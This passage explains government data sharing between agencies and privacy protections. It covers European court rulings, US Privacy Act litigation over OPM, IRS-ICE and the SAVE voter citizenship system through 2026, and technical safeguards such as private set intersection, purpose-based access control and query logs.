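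The Federal Constitutional Court's later decision *Certain powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office for data collection* (2024) gives Botta's argument some support. The judges rejected part of the rules under which the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) stored data as a precaution. But the case did not concern analysis platforms. Until the court decides the pending complaints, the claim that the new laws are unconstitutional remains a prediction.

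The courts wanted parliaments to decide openly which intrusions were justified, and to write limits into the law that outsiders could check. They did not demand less sharing. By that standard, the Dutch act improves on SyRI, while the German laws have kept much of the breadth that the Constitutional Court objected to in 2023.

### A drafting checklist

Suppose a government wants to compare benefit claims with the register of residents to find claimants who live with an undeclared partner. The middle column shows the kind of wording that caused problems in these cases or would raise the same objections. Courts are more likely to accept the wording in the right-hand column.

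| Item | Risky wording | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Data types | "Data necessary to combat fraud" | Names, birth dates, addresses and registration dates. No health data, free-text notes or data from covert surveillance |
| Trigger | "In justified individual cases" | When a claimant applies or reports a change of household, or when an official records specific facts that cast doubt on the claim |
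| Method | "By automated data analysis" | Comparison of the listed fields. No scoring of people, and no system that can change its own criteria |
| People covered | "Persons whose data the partners hold" | Current claimants and adults registered at their address |
| Retention | "No longer than necessary" | Records without a mismatch deleted within a day, and mismatches after six months unless an official has opened a case. No permanent pool |
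| Oversight | "Each partner assesses whether its data is necessary" | An independent body approves the whole combination, inspects the method, checks random searches and can stop the system. The agency tells people when it investigates them because of a match |

The items depend on one another. A police law may allow a wider range of data and methods if it permits searches only when there is an identifiable danger to life, but a law that permits searches before any such danger exists needs tight limits on both. The time limits in the table are examples, since none of the three courts set a general period for welfare data.

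The main limits on data and methods belong in the statute. An agency can set technical details, such as how software treats a misspelled name, in published regulations. Each search also needs a short written reason, because a reviewer who sees only a log of names and times cannot tell whether the trigger for the search was present.

Before the bill goes to parliament, the drafters should ask someone outside the agency to find the most intrusive search that the text would allow. If that person finds that the agency could list every claimant who has moved house twice in a year and rank them by suspicion, the drafters have to either forbid that search or justify it, because a promise that staff would never run it will not help in court.

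## Applying United States law to sharing between agencies

An American federal agency that wants records for an incompatible purpose can often rely on a notice it writes itself, whereas a European agency usually needs a new statute. To decide whether one federal agency may give records to another, a lawyer would start with the Privacy Act of 1974, then check the computer matching rules that Congress added in 1988 and look for a secrecy statute that protects the particular type of record. The last step is to check whether another law overrides all of these. The Supreme Court relied on that step in September 2026 when it let the government resume searching Social Security records to check voters' citizenship.

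### The Privacy Act's ban and its exceptions

In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data centre that would combine agencies' files, probably using Social Security numbers to identify people. The proposal caused an outcry, and Congress held hearings and later passed the Privacy Act, as Judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026) recounted in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. The Act bars a federal agency from disclosing a record about a person to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent. The ban covers files from which the agency retrieves information by name, number or another personal identifier. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so most people ICE wants to deport cannot rely on it.

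The Act has twelve exceptions. The need-to-know exception lets an agency's own staff see records they need for their duties. For example, a Social Security clerk may open a claimant's file to decide a claim, but not to find out where a former husband lives. Staff of other agencies cannot use this exception, so a case may depend on whether a visiting official counts as an employee of the agency whose files he opens.

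Agencies share records more often under the routine use exception, which lets them disclose records for a purpose that is both published and compatible with the original reason for collecting them. An agency publishes its routine uses in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, along with the types of people and records in the system and the sources of those records. The public must get at least 30 days to comment before a new use begins. The agency must also list the routine uses on the form it uses to collect the information, or on a separate sheet that people can keep.

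Another exception, for law enforcement, requires a written request from the head of the agency that wants the records. The request must specify which part of the record the agency wants and the investigation or other enforcement work it is for, so the exception is poorly suited to bulk transfers.

### How a broad routine use can empty the rule

Suppose a federal agency lends money to farmers and publishes a routine use that lets it tell the Treasury which borrowers have defaulted, so that the Treasury can warn other federal lenders. A farmer who reads the notice can tell who will get the information and why. If the agency instead published a routine use for disclosure "to any federal, state or local agency, to assist it in its lawful functions", almost any transfer would fit, so the duty to publish would limit almost nothing. The only remaining protection would be the requirement that the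 new purpose be compatible with the original one.

That protection depends on who decides what is compatible. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, suggested in 1987 that a routine use could cover whatever was "necessary and proper". Several courts have required a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the purpose of collecting a record and the purpose of disclosing it. A warning about defaulted loans would probably pass the courts' stricter test because both purposes concern lending. A search of the farmers' files for people who employ unauthorised immigrants probably would not, even though it is also a proper task for a government.

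In 1993, a dissenting appeals judge complained that courts deferred so much to agencies that the government had given up its duty to keep records confidential "lock, stock and barrel". The Supreme Court has since told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. Sooknanan therefore refused to follow OMB's reading, which appears nowhere in the Act.

The Privacy Act gives a reviewer less guidance than the GDPR's five factors, because its test is only the word "compatible" as courts have interpreted it. A reviewer can compensate by rewriting each routine use as a sentence that names the recipient, the data and the decision the data will inform. If the agency cannot supply all three, the routine use is too broad to limit sharing.

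Someone whose data an agency has misused also has limited remedies. People can sue for damages under the Privacy Act, but in 2012 the Supreme Court limited these to proven financial loss, which people can seldom show. Lawsuits to stop data sharing therefore usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful agency decisions. The government argues that people can't use that act for this purpose because the Privacy Act has its own, narrower list of orders a court can make. Sooknanan rejected the argument, relying on a 1988 decision by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. If the government wins, the ban on disclosure will remain, but people will find it much harder to get a court to enforce it before an agency shares their data.

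### The 1988 rules on computer matching

By the 1980s, agencies were comparing computer files to find people who received benefits they did not qualify for. Congress responded with the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which added rules for comparing records to check eligibility for federal benefits or recover payments. The act also covers comparisons of federal personnel and payroll records.

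Before such a match begins, the agencies must sign a written agreement that states the match's purpose and legal basis, the records involved and the expected savings. A board of senior officials at each agency reviews the agreement. The board normally needs a cost-benefit analysis showing that the match is likely to save more than it costs, although it can waive this requirement. Agreements expire after 18 months unless the agencies renew them, so the board has a chance to compare the expected savings with the results.

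The rules also protect people whom a match picks out. An agency may not cut or refuse a benefit because of a match until it has done the following:

1. An official has checked the information independently. The board can waive this step for certain types of information if it is highly confident that they are accurate.
2. The agency has told the person what it found and how to contest it.
3. The person has had time to respond, normally 30 days unless the benefit programme sets a different period.

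Michigan's MiDAS system went wrong because it skipped the first of these steps and often failed at the second. But the federal rules have large gaps. They exempt statistical research and some law enforcement work, and their definition of matching centres on benefits, payments and personnel. A state checking whether its voters are citizens is doing none of those three, so a voter may lack protections that someone would have before losing food aid, even though losing the right to vote is also serious.

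The 1988 law also states that it does not authorise a national data bank that merges different agencies' records on individuals, or the direct linking of agencies' computer systems. An agency therefore cannot cite a matching agreement as its authority for either, although this clause does not prohibit them.

### Secrecy statutes and override clauses

Some records are covered by laws stricter than the Privacy Act. After that act passed, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) continued to disclose people's names, addresses and Social Security numbers to identify those who might have failed to file a tax return. A commission that Congress had created to study privacy found the IRS's obligations uncertain and recommended that Congress decide when such disclosures were allowed. Congress did so in 1976. Under Section 6103 of the tax code, information from tax returns is confidential unless the code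 itself permits its disclosure. The IRS cannot loosen this rule by publishing a broad routine use.

Social Security records have had special protection for even longer. The Social Security Board's first regulation, issued in 1937, restricted their disclosure, and Congress put the rule into law in 1939. A 1990 provision makes Social Security numbers and related records confidential if officials obtain or maintain them under a law passed on or after 1 October 1990.

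Congress can also override its own protections with a clause stating that a provision applies "notwithstanding" other laws, so that the provision prevails if they conflict. The lawyer therefore has to read this clause as closely as the secrecy law itself and check which information, agencies and actions it covers.

### DOGE and the personnel files

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) holds sensitive records about tens of millions of federal employees, retirees and job applicants. In January 2025 it began opening them to agents of DOGE, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk then led. The lawsuit that followed was about who could access the databases and did not involve machine learning or matching.

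In June 2025, about five months after the access began, Judge Denise Cote in New York issued a preliminary injunction. She issued her final ruling on 20 October 2026. Trujillo (2026) reports in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* that Cote held that OPM had violated both the Privacy Act's limits on disclosure between agencies and its duty to keep records secure and confidential. Trujillo works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that helped bring the case.

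The government said that the agents were there to modernise OPM's technology, but Cote found nothing in the evidence to show that this was why OPM granted about twenty people "sweeping and expedited access". A new administration can reasonably want outside engineers to repair old systems, and those engineers sometimes need to see real data. An engineer replacing a payroll program, for example, may need to know how its tables are organised and to test the replacement on some sample records, but does not necessarily need every employee's file.

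Many of the agents have since left the government, and OPM has withdrawn their access. Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. The hardest part may be finding out what the agents copied, since withdrawing their access does not recover any copies they made.

### Tax addresses and aid records

In June 2025, ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of 1.28 million people. The IRS compared the list with its own files using ordinary record matching, and in August it sent ICE about 47,000 addresses. The tax code lets investigators of non-tax crimes obtain some information from the IRS, but only if their request already includes the taxpayer's name and address. An investigator can therefore ask for a newer address for someone the government has already located once, but not for the address of someone known only by name.

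Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly blocked the sharing in November 2025, about three and a half months after the transfer. ICE had failed to supply proper addresses for many of the people on its list. The D.C. Circuit upheld the block on 8 September 2026.

Earlier that year, the same appeals court had ruled against immigrant groups who challenged the agreement between the IRS and ICE. As Sooknanan describes that decision, the agreement only explained how officials would carry out disclosures that the tax code already authorised, so it had no legal effect that anyone could challenge. The two rulings are consistent, because officials can break the statute while carrying out a lawful agreement. An audit of such an arrangement should cover the actual requests as well as the agreement.

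In these disputes, the government argues that it already holds the data and needs it to enforce other laws. This argument succeeded in a case about the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), where a court refused to block the sharing of aid recipients' data. A court that refuses to block a transfer has not necessarily found it lawful, but the receiving agency can use the data in the meantime.

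### How SAVE came to search Social Security records

The Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system, or SAVE, began as a check on immigrants who applied for public benefits. Congress ordered its creation in 1986, and DHS now runs it. For nearly four decades, officials entered one person's immigration number at a time, and SAVE searched immigration records. States began using it to check voters in 2005, but it could rarely confirm the citizenship of people born in the United States, because most of them have no immigration file.

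On 25 March 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to give election officials access to systems for verifying voters' citizenship, and told the Social Security Administration (SSA) to make its databases available. On 22 May, DHS launched a modified version of SAVE, which had been a tool for checking individual immigrants. Officials could now search by Social Security number for anyone who had one, including citizens born in the country, and could upload long lists of people at once.

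The new system uses record matching and fixed rules. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) and the government's own account, in Sauer (2026), *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, describe what happens to a query:

1. A state official uploads a spreadsheet with each voter's name, date of birth, reason for the check, and full or partial Social Security number or an immigration number.
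2. SAVE sends these details to SSA, which compares them with its own records.
3. SSA tells DHS whether the name, birth date and number match. It also returns a citizenship code, the state or country of birth, any immigration number it holds and whether the person has died. If the state supplied only part of a Social Security number, SSA gives DHS the whole number.
4. If SSA's records show that the person is a living citizen, SAVE reports this to the state and the search ends.
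5. If they don't, and an immigration number is available, SAVE searches 16 more government systems. An analyst reviews cases that are still unresolved, and may look at paper records.
6. If SAVE cannot confirm citizenship, the state has to ask for more searches or contact the voter for proof.

According to Sauer, the government's top lawyer before the Supreme Court, the state never receives a full Social Security number that it did not already have. This limits one risk, but in step 3 DHS obtains facts from SSA that the state never sees. A description of only what the state sends and receives would omit that flow.

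### Why citizens can fail the check

Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens. They have no duty to tell SSA when they naturalise, so its records may still list them as foreigners until they ask for a new card or claim a benefit. SSA considers its citizenship data accurate for its own programmes but warns that the data may be out of date for other uses. The tax data used in Robodebt was likewise suited to its original purpose but unreliable for the new one.

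In internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025, DHS warned that gaps in SSA's data could produce false results and stated that the modified system was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. In Travis County, Texas, an independent investigation found that 25% of the people SAVE had identified as noncitizens had already proved their citizenship. The share who were citizens could be higher, because others may have been citizens who had not submitted proof.

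The plaintiffs found four naturalised citizens in Texas whom the state had asked to prove their citizenship. Two did so and stayed on the voter roll. The state cancelled the registrations of the other two, one of whom learned of it only afterwards and had to make several phone calls to find out what had happened.

Sauer points out that states made 59.7 million requests to check voters between January 2025 and April 2026, and he treats the four Texans as a sign that harm is rare. But the first months of that period came before the new system, and the four are people the plaintiffs found, not a count of everyone affected. A better argument for the government is that the update let SAVE confirm the citizenship of many more people. Sauer also notes that the lower courts never found the new version less accurate than the old one.

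An invented example shows how the system can work well overall even when most of the people it fails to clear are citizens. Suppose a state checks 5 million voters, of whom 300,000 are naturalised citizens and 100 are not citizens. SSA's records are out of date for 30,000 of the naturalised voters, and DHS confirms the citizenship of 28,500 of those. SAVE then clears 99.97% of the citizens, but the state still writes to 1,600 people, of whom 1,500, or 94%, are naturalised citizens.

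### The June 2026 judgment against SAVE

The League of Women Voters, which registers voters and campaigns for voting rights, sued on 30 September 2025 with several of its branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), according to EPIC's *LawFold*. In November, Judge Sooknanan refused to suspend the system because the plaintiffs had not shown that it would cause irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through it, and citizens began to lose their registrations, which provided the evidence of harm that the plaintiffs had lacked.

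On 22 June 2026, 13 months after the launch, Sooknanan set aside the modified system and the notices describing it. She gave several reasons.

The system violated the 1990 secrecy rule for Social Security numbers. The judge treated this point as conceded because the government had not disputed it in its original arguments.

It also broke the Privacy Act's ban on disclosure. SSA had collected people's details to administer benefits and work authorisation, and she saw no connection between those purposes and states' checks on voters. The government replied that SSA issues Social Security numbers and so does not "collect" them. She answered that SSA attaches each number to a name and other details that people supply, which makes the number part of a record.

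DHS had published its notice on 31 October 2025 and SSA on 12 November, more than five months after the launch. Under DHS's notice, the modified system took effect immediately and the new routine uses took effect on the last day for comments. One of these uses let DHS send records to SSA, other governments and "other authorized entities" to help users of SAVE determine someone's citizenship, if DHS had approved an agreement. Its description covered the citizenship check but not the decisions that might follow from it. Sooknanan held that publishing the notice afterwards could not repair the breach, because the Act gives the public a chance to object before a new use begins.

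Finally, the agencies had not considered people who had relied on the old arrangement. For example, a nurse who naturalised in 2010 had no reason to correct her Social Security file if it affected only her pension, and nobody told her that her ability to vote would later depend on it.

The government had stronger arguments about need than about procedure. Federal law requires states to keep their voter rolls accurate, and five states had sued because the old SAVE could not resolve most of their queries. Sauer adds that SAVE neither labels anyone a noncitizen nor removes anyone from a voter roll. He argues that only the states can cause that harm, and that sharing numbers within the government is not a privacy injury. But DHS's standard agreement requires states to follow up when SAVE cannot confirm citizenship, so the letters were a predictable result. In his argument about sharing, Sauer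 also treats all federal offices as one setting. If that were right, the Privacy Act's ban on disclosure between agencies would have little effect.

DHS switched off the modified system after the judgment. During the League's case, however, it had settled with Florida, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio by promising to keep searches by Social Security number and bulk uploads. On 7 July a federal judge in Florida ordered DHS to keep that promise, so it restored some features for those four states and left them off for everyone else. The settlement gave the government a court order requiring features that another court was examining, and Sooknanan doubted that this was consistent with good faith.

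On 4 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit declined, by two votes to one, to suspend her judgment during the appeal. The government had by then begun to argue that the 1990 secrecy rule did not apply, because SSA gathers Social Security numbers under a much older law. The majority would not excuse the government for raising this argument too late, and found that it was not strong enough even if considered. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented, and Law & Crime quotes his view that the "quite unusual circumstances" justified excusing the delay.

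### Section 1373 and the Supreme Court

On 25 September 2026 the Supreme Court granted the stay by six votes to three, allowing the government to use the system "for now", in the words of CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database to check voter*. The majority relied mainly on Section 1373 of Title 8 of the US Code, which comes from an immigration law of 1996. It has three parts:

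- Subsection (a) forbids government bodies and officials to prohibit or restrict anyone in government from exchanging information about citizenship or immigration status with DHS.
- Subsection (b) forbids people and agencies to stop government bodies from requesting, keeping or exchanging information about immigration status.
- Subsection (c) requires DHS to answer when a federal, state or local agency asks about someone's citizenship or immigration status for a lawful purpose.

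Subsections (a) and (b) both apply "notwithstanding any other provision of Federal, State, or local law". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority reasoned that when Congress banned interference with these exchanges, it necessarily authorised DHS to request and receive the information. Otherwise, it reasoned, an SSA official would break the Privacy Act by sending citizenship data to DHS and break Section 1373 by withholding it. The majority thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted this, so it concluded that Section 1373 probably overrides other laws' limits on disclosure. It also read subsection (c) as a sign that Congress had expected an information-sharing system like the modified SAVE.

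Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by the Court's two other liberal justices. She argued that the override clauses apply to restrictions imposed by officials and agencies, not to secrecy that Congress itself requires by law. The majority called this distinction illusory, reasoning that refusing to share information because a law forbids it also restricts the exchange.

Suppose the head of SSA orders staff never to tell DHS who is a citizen. The majority and Jackson would agree that Section 1373 forbids that order. If the head of SSA instead refuses to share the information because the Social Security Act makes the records confidential, the majority would treat the refusal like the order, while Jackson would consider the official to be obeying Congress.

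The majority's reading gives full effect to the word "federal" in the phrase about other laws. Sauer adds that judges normally avoid reading one statute as silently repealing another, but that this presumption does not apply when Congress has written "notwithstanding". The rest of the 1996 law supports the other reading. As Sooknanan pointed out, the same law created a temporary programme to let employers check workers' Social Security numbers. SSA could only confirm or fail to confirm the details, and the programme's data could not be used for any other purpose. Congress is unlikely to have written such careful limits if another section of the law already let SSA share citizenship data freely with DHS. Justice Department lawyers also concluded in 1999 that Section 1373(a) did not clearly authorise officials to disclose census information that another federal law kept secret. If the Supreme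 Court's reading becomes final, it is hard to see why a citizenship answer in a confidential census file would be safer than one in a Social Security file.

Even on the majority's reading, the clauses cover only information regarding citizenship or immigration status, and DHS must be on one side of the exchanges in subsection (a). They would not let SSA send earnings records to a debt collector. It is less clear whether a birth date or a full Social Security number counts as information regarding citizenship. Sauer argues that "regarding" makes the clause broad, and SAVE needs some details to find the right person. But an agency could use the same argument for almost any fact that helps identify someone, so lawmakers who write such a clause should list the fields it covers.

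### The voter with an outdated record

To have standing, the right to bring a lawsuit, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. An organisation can rely on an injury to one of its members. The U.S. Supreme Court based standing on a member called J. Doe 4 in the court papers. She was a naturalised citizen registered to vote in Louisiana, which used the modified SAVE, and SSA's records did not show that she had become a citizen. The justices thought that Louisiana would probably have asked her for more proof, and that having to provide it is an injury even if she would have kept her registration.

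The majority therefore accepted that the system was likely to burden a lawful voter because of a bad record. This supported standing, which only gets a plaintiff into court. The majority still let the government run the system because it thought that the plaintiffs would probably lose on the law, and that the government would suffer irreparable harm if it could not use the system it considered best for answering states' questions.

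Jackson objected that the majority had weighed only the harm to the government. According to Stella, in *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database*, Jackson argued that burdening or disenfranchising even a few lawful voters outweighs any harm to a government that probably lacks the authority to act. The article is from Democracy Docket, a voting-rights outlet that criticised the stay. Jackson's argument about harm depends partly on her view of Section 1373. If the statute requires DHS to answer states' questions, the government has more to lose from a ban, but the harm to voters is the same.

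A stay leaves the case undecided. To get one, the government had to show a reasonable probability that four justices would agree to hear the case, a fair prospect that a majority would reverse the judgment, and likely irreparable harm. The Court predicted the outcome without full argument, and the D.C. Circuit still has to decide the appeal. The justices could change their minds, but officials planning a similar system will reasonably give weight to a prediction by six of them. Those officials should also plan for the possibility that a later ruling will stop them from using the system.

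### What decided the cases

| Case | What decided it | From the start of sharing to the first order against it | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM | The Privacy Act's limits on disclosure and its security rules | About 5 months | Access unlawful, remedy undecided |
| IRS | The tax code's detailed conditions for disclosure | About 3½ months | D.C. Circuit upheld the block |
| SAVE | First the Privacy Act and Social Security secrecy, then an override clause | 13 months | Supreme Court stayed the judgment during the appeal |

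A specific secrecy statute was the most effective protection in the IRS case, because a judge could compare each request with a list of conditions. A secrecy statute also applied to SAVE, but the Supreme Court thought the override clause would probably defeat that statute. The strength of a secrecy law therefore depends partly on other laws, which its drafters may not have known about. Similarly, in the dispute over Medicaid records, a 1952 statute compelled disclosure. OPM had no such clause to rely on, because Section 1373 does not cover access to personnel files. The clause would not clearly have helped the IRS either, because a home address is weak evidence of citizenship.

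Standing did not stop the challenge to SAVE, but the plaintiffs lost their first request in November 2025 because they had not proved harm. Ten months later, the government's own claim of harm helped it win the stay. A court cannot undo everything that happens before it rules. ICE had already received the addresses when a judge blocked the sharing, and Texas had cancelled registrations before anyone switched off SAVE. A lawyer reviewing a data-sharing plan should therefore ask for the published notice, the accuracy tests and a written opinion on every override clause before the agencies share any records. A group opposing the plan should start looking early for people with wrong records, since a judge may want to see someone like J. Doe 4 before ruling on the system at all.

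## Building purposes into databases and noticing breaches

In most of the American cases, judges intervened only after data had moved. A database can enforce some limits earlier by refusing requests that fall outside them. How well this works depends on where the records are kept and how much each answer reveals.

### Four ways to share records

Suppose a benefits agency pays a rent subsidy to people who don't own a home. It wants to know which of its 50,000 claimants are among the 3 million homeowners in the land registry. The registry also holds each property's address, value and mortgage.

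The two bodies could copy both files into one central store. They could instead keep the files separate and let officials look up one claimant's registry entry at a time. Or the registry could answer only yes or no when asked whether someone owns a home. Finally, they could use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals who is on both lists but not who else is on either.

| Design | What it prevents | What it costs | How it can still creep |
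|---|---|---|---|
| Central store | Little by itself, though it puts the access rules and logs in one place | One break-in exposes everything, and copies go out of date | Anyone with access can ask a new question immediately |
| Separate stores, single queries | Browsing and searching across all the sources | Every source needs a connection, and officials miss patterns that involve many people | Software can send single queries by the million |
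| Yes-or-no answers | Disclosure of details such as a property's value | Somebody has to define each question in advance | Many small questions can reveal the whole record |
| Private set intersection | Disclosure of anyone who is on only one list | It needs specialist software and exact identifiers, and errors are hard to trace | One side can put the whole population on its list |

The central store makes some kinds of fraud easier to detect. If forty people claim different benefits but use the same bank account, an official who looks up one person at a time may never notice. An agency with that problem could combine the records for one analysis and then delete the copy. The longer it keeps the copy, the more likely staff are to make more copies, as happened with the Medicaid file.

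Yes-or-no answers reveal less, but a series of them can reveal an exact figure. An official who may ask whether someone's income is above any chosen amount can halve the range with each question, so sixteen answers are enough to find any income below €65,536 to the nearest euro. The body that holds the data should therefore fix the threshold and limit how often anyone can ask about the same person. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (2026) proposes a more flexible version, in which software works out the smallest part of a record that a request justifies before the holder releases anything.

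A bare "yes" can also mislead. A claimant may have inherited a twentieth of a derelict farmhouse, which the official would see in the full entry but not in the answer. After a "yes", the agency should ask the claimant about the property before stopping the subsidy.

### Comparing lists without showing them

With yes-or-no answers, the registry learns who claims the subsidy, because the agency has to name each person. Private set intersection avoids this. One common version works as follows, with tiny numbers for illustration:

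1. Both bodies use the same public formula to turn each person's citizen number into a starting number.
2. The agency raises each of its starting numbers to a secret power, here 3, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. It sends the remainders to the registry.
3. The registry does the same to these remainders with its own secret power, here 5, and returns them in the same order.
4. The registry also applies its secret power to its own starting numbers and sends the results in random order. The agency then applies its power to them.
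5. The agency compares the two lists. The order in which the powers are applied makes no difference, so a person on both lists ends up with the same number on each.

| Person | On whose list | Starting number | After one secret power | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Both | 4 | 18 from the agency, 12 from the registry | 3 |
| Ben | Agency only | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| Cleo | Registry only | 5 | 20 | 19 |

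The number 3 appears on both lists, so the agency learns that Ana owns a home. The agency also sees a 19 from the registry, but can't tell that it stands for Cleo. The registry learns how many people the agency asked about, but not who they are. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret powers by trying them all, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent technique.

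The method needs identifiers that match exactly, because a single wrong digit produces an unrelated result. It also can't stop the agency from submitting a dishonest list. If the agency entered every citizen number in the country, the overlap would be the registry's complete list of homeowners. The registry can cap the size of the list but can't read the entries, so an independent auditor needs to check what the agency submits. Even an honest comparison may be improper if, for example, one list came from an addiction clinic, because the overlap would itself be sensitive.

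### Attaching purposes to records

Whichever design an agency chooses, its software can also check why someone wants a record. *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) argued that databases should have a duty of privacy like the one in the doctors' oath. In its design, the database stores the permitted purposes with the data from the moment of collection and filters each query against them.

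*Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) developed this into a formal model. Each request states a purpose, and the system checks whether the user's job allows that purpose and whether the data may be used for it. For example, a claimant's address might be labelled for benefit and audit purposes, and her medical notes only for care. An auditor who requests her whole file for an audit would get the address and a blank where the notes would be.

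Purposes can also form a hierarchy. If "audit" includes both random checks and fraud investigations, permission for "audit" covers both. *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, by Byun and Li, describes a later version that adds explicit prohibitions. A privacy officer could then permit audits in general but forbid using a particular field to investigate fraud.

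Rules can be even more detailed. In *Scalable Enforcement of Fine Grained Access Control Policies* (2025), each rule specifies who may see which rows of a table and for what purpose, and the database allows only what a rule permits. For example, one person might let a colleague see her location except when she is in her office. A national register with several such rules per person would contain millions of rules, and checking them quickly becomes a serious problem.

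Researchers have built purpose checks for widely used databases such as Oracle, PostgreSQL and MongoDB, but *Messaging with Purpose Limitation* (2021) found that organisations mostly relied on administrative procedures to enforce purpose limitation. It also noted that the existing tools covered only data that stays in a database. Once an official exports a table to a spreadsheet, the database can no longer check what anyone does with it.

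### Following the data through a company's software

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has built a system called Policy Zones to keep those checks in force after data leaves its first database. The company previously checked access at individual points and tracked where data came from and where it went. According to Meta (2024), this worked on a small scale, but engineers still had to audit too many tables and programs. Policy Zones controls who can open data and how programs process it and pass it on. For example, if a program reads data that Meta may use only for security, such a system can stop the program from writing the results to a table used for advertising.

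Meta (2025) reports using Policy Zones across its apps, in the systems that process its stored data in bulk. This shows that a very large organisation can run purpose checks on ordinary software, but not how much misuse the checks prevent. Meta's engineers have also described the difficulties, and one of them, Diana Marsala, gave a talk about the early approaches that failed (Marsala (2025), in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*).

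Another difficulty is "label creep", which *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) lists among the main challenges. If every result inherits the restrictions on all the data that went into it, restrictions spread until hardly anyone can use anything. Engineers then have to reclassify some results as less restricted. This may well be justified for a count of users per country, but may not be for a list of users with the names removed. An auditor should pay particular attention to these decisions, because each one can allow data to be used beyond its original purpose.

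### What combined data may be used for

When an agency joins records with different permitted purposes, a sound default is that the result may serve only the purposes that all its sources allow. In mathematical terms, the permitted purposes of the result are the intersection of the sources' sets. With tax and benefit data, for example:

{tax, audit} ∩ {benefit, audit} = {audit}

Auditors may use the joined table, but the tax office may not use it to assess tax, and the benefits agency may not use it to decide claims. Adding health data collected only for care leaves nothing:

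{audit} ∩ {care} = { }

Nobody may use this table for any purpose without new legal authority. Suppose parliament then lets auditors use the dates of hospital stays, because some benefits stop when a claimant is in hospital. The dates are now labelled {care, audit}, so the agency can include them in the table for audits, but the diagnoses are still labelled {care} and must stay out. The agency should therefore label individual fields, because a single label on the whole health database would force it to either exclude the dates or admit the diagnoses.

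Under this rule, adding a source can never add a purpose. But an agency that pools data often lets every partner use all of it for its own work. In the first example, that would give the joined table the purposes {tax, benefit, audit}, and the tax office could search benefit files it previously had no right to see. *Purpose-based access policy on provenance and data algebra* (2019) gives formal rules for merging several parties' policies, covering both permitted and prohibited purposes. The cautious way to merge prohibitions is to keep them all, so that a use forbidden for any one source is also forbidden for the combined data.

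The rule works only if the agencies use each word to mean the same thing. At the tax office, "audit" may mean checking tax returns, while at the benefits agency it means checking the agency's own payments. If so, the two sets have only a word in common, and their true intersection is empty. Computer scientists have no single model of purpose that would settle this. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes models that represent purposes as a hierarchy, a graph or the steps of a plan. Before joining their data, the agencies should agree on written definitions and tie each one to a legal provision.

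A shared purpose is only a minimum condition for combining data. The joined table may reveal something that neither source contained, such as a hidden relationship, so someone still has to assess whether an audit justifies revealing it.

### When the stated purpose is false

The system can't verify that a stated purpose is true. An auditor who wants to know where his former wife lives can type "audit" and pass every check. Restricting each purpose to certain jobs means fewer people could do this, but it doesn't stop someone whose job gives them access. Strict limits can also be dangerous, so some hospitals let doctors open any patient's record to avoid waiting for permission in an emergency.

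*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) treats a purpose as a goal and gives a way to check whether an official's actions fit a plan for achieving it. An auditor who opens a claim, compares the address with the register and writes to the claimant is acting like someone doing an audit, but one who opens a single file late at night and does nothing with it is not. The paper also describes a method that flags requests that look unlike earlier ones made for the same purpose. Both approaches can identify suspicious behaviour, but they will miss an official who makes his snooping look like ordinary work and may flag an honest one with an unusual case.

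A simpler safeguard is to require a case number along with the purpose. The software can then check that the case exists, is assigned to the official making the query, and concerns the person whose record he wants. He could still invent a case, but that would leave a false document that a colleague could find. When an AI agent sends hundreds of queries for one request, the case number also links each query to the person who made the request.

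### Logs, audits and expiry dates

Since some false requests will succeed, an agency also needs ways to notice them afterwards. A useful query log records who made each request, when, about whom, for which case and purpose, and which fields the database returned. The people who run the database shouldn't be able to edit the log, because they may have misused the data themselves.

An outside auditor can't read every entry in the query log but can draw a random sample. If 1% of queries are improper, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are improper, the auditor needs about 3,000 for the same chance. These figures assume that the auditor recognises an improper query on sight. In practice, someone has to compare each sampled query with the case file, which takes much longer than reading the log.

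Expiry dates limit the damage from whatever the auditor misses. The system can delete records on their expiry date unless someone has opened a case. Permissions can also expire, as the American matching agreements do.

### Estonia's data tracker

Estonia lets citizens look for misuse themselves. Its public bodies keep separate databases and query one another through X-Road, a data exchange system that has run since 2001 and does not depend on machine learning. X-Road carried almost 986 million requests in 2018, according to e-Estonia, which promotes the country's digital services. No auditor could check them all, but a citizen can often tell when a query about her makes no sense.

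Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse* explains that the Data Tracker, on the state's online portal, lets people see who has looked at their data in government registers and when. Its coverage depends on the agencies. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* page says that the authority supplies a standard format for reporting use, but each database's owner has to build the connection.

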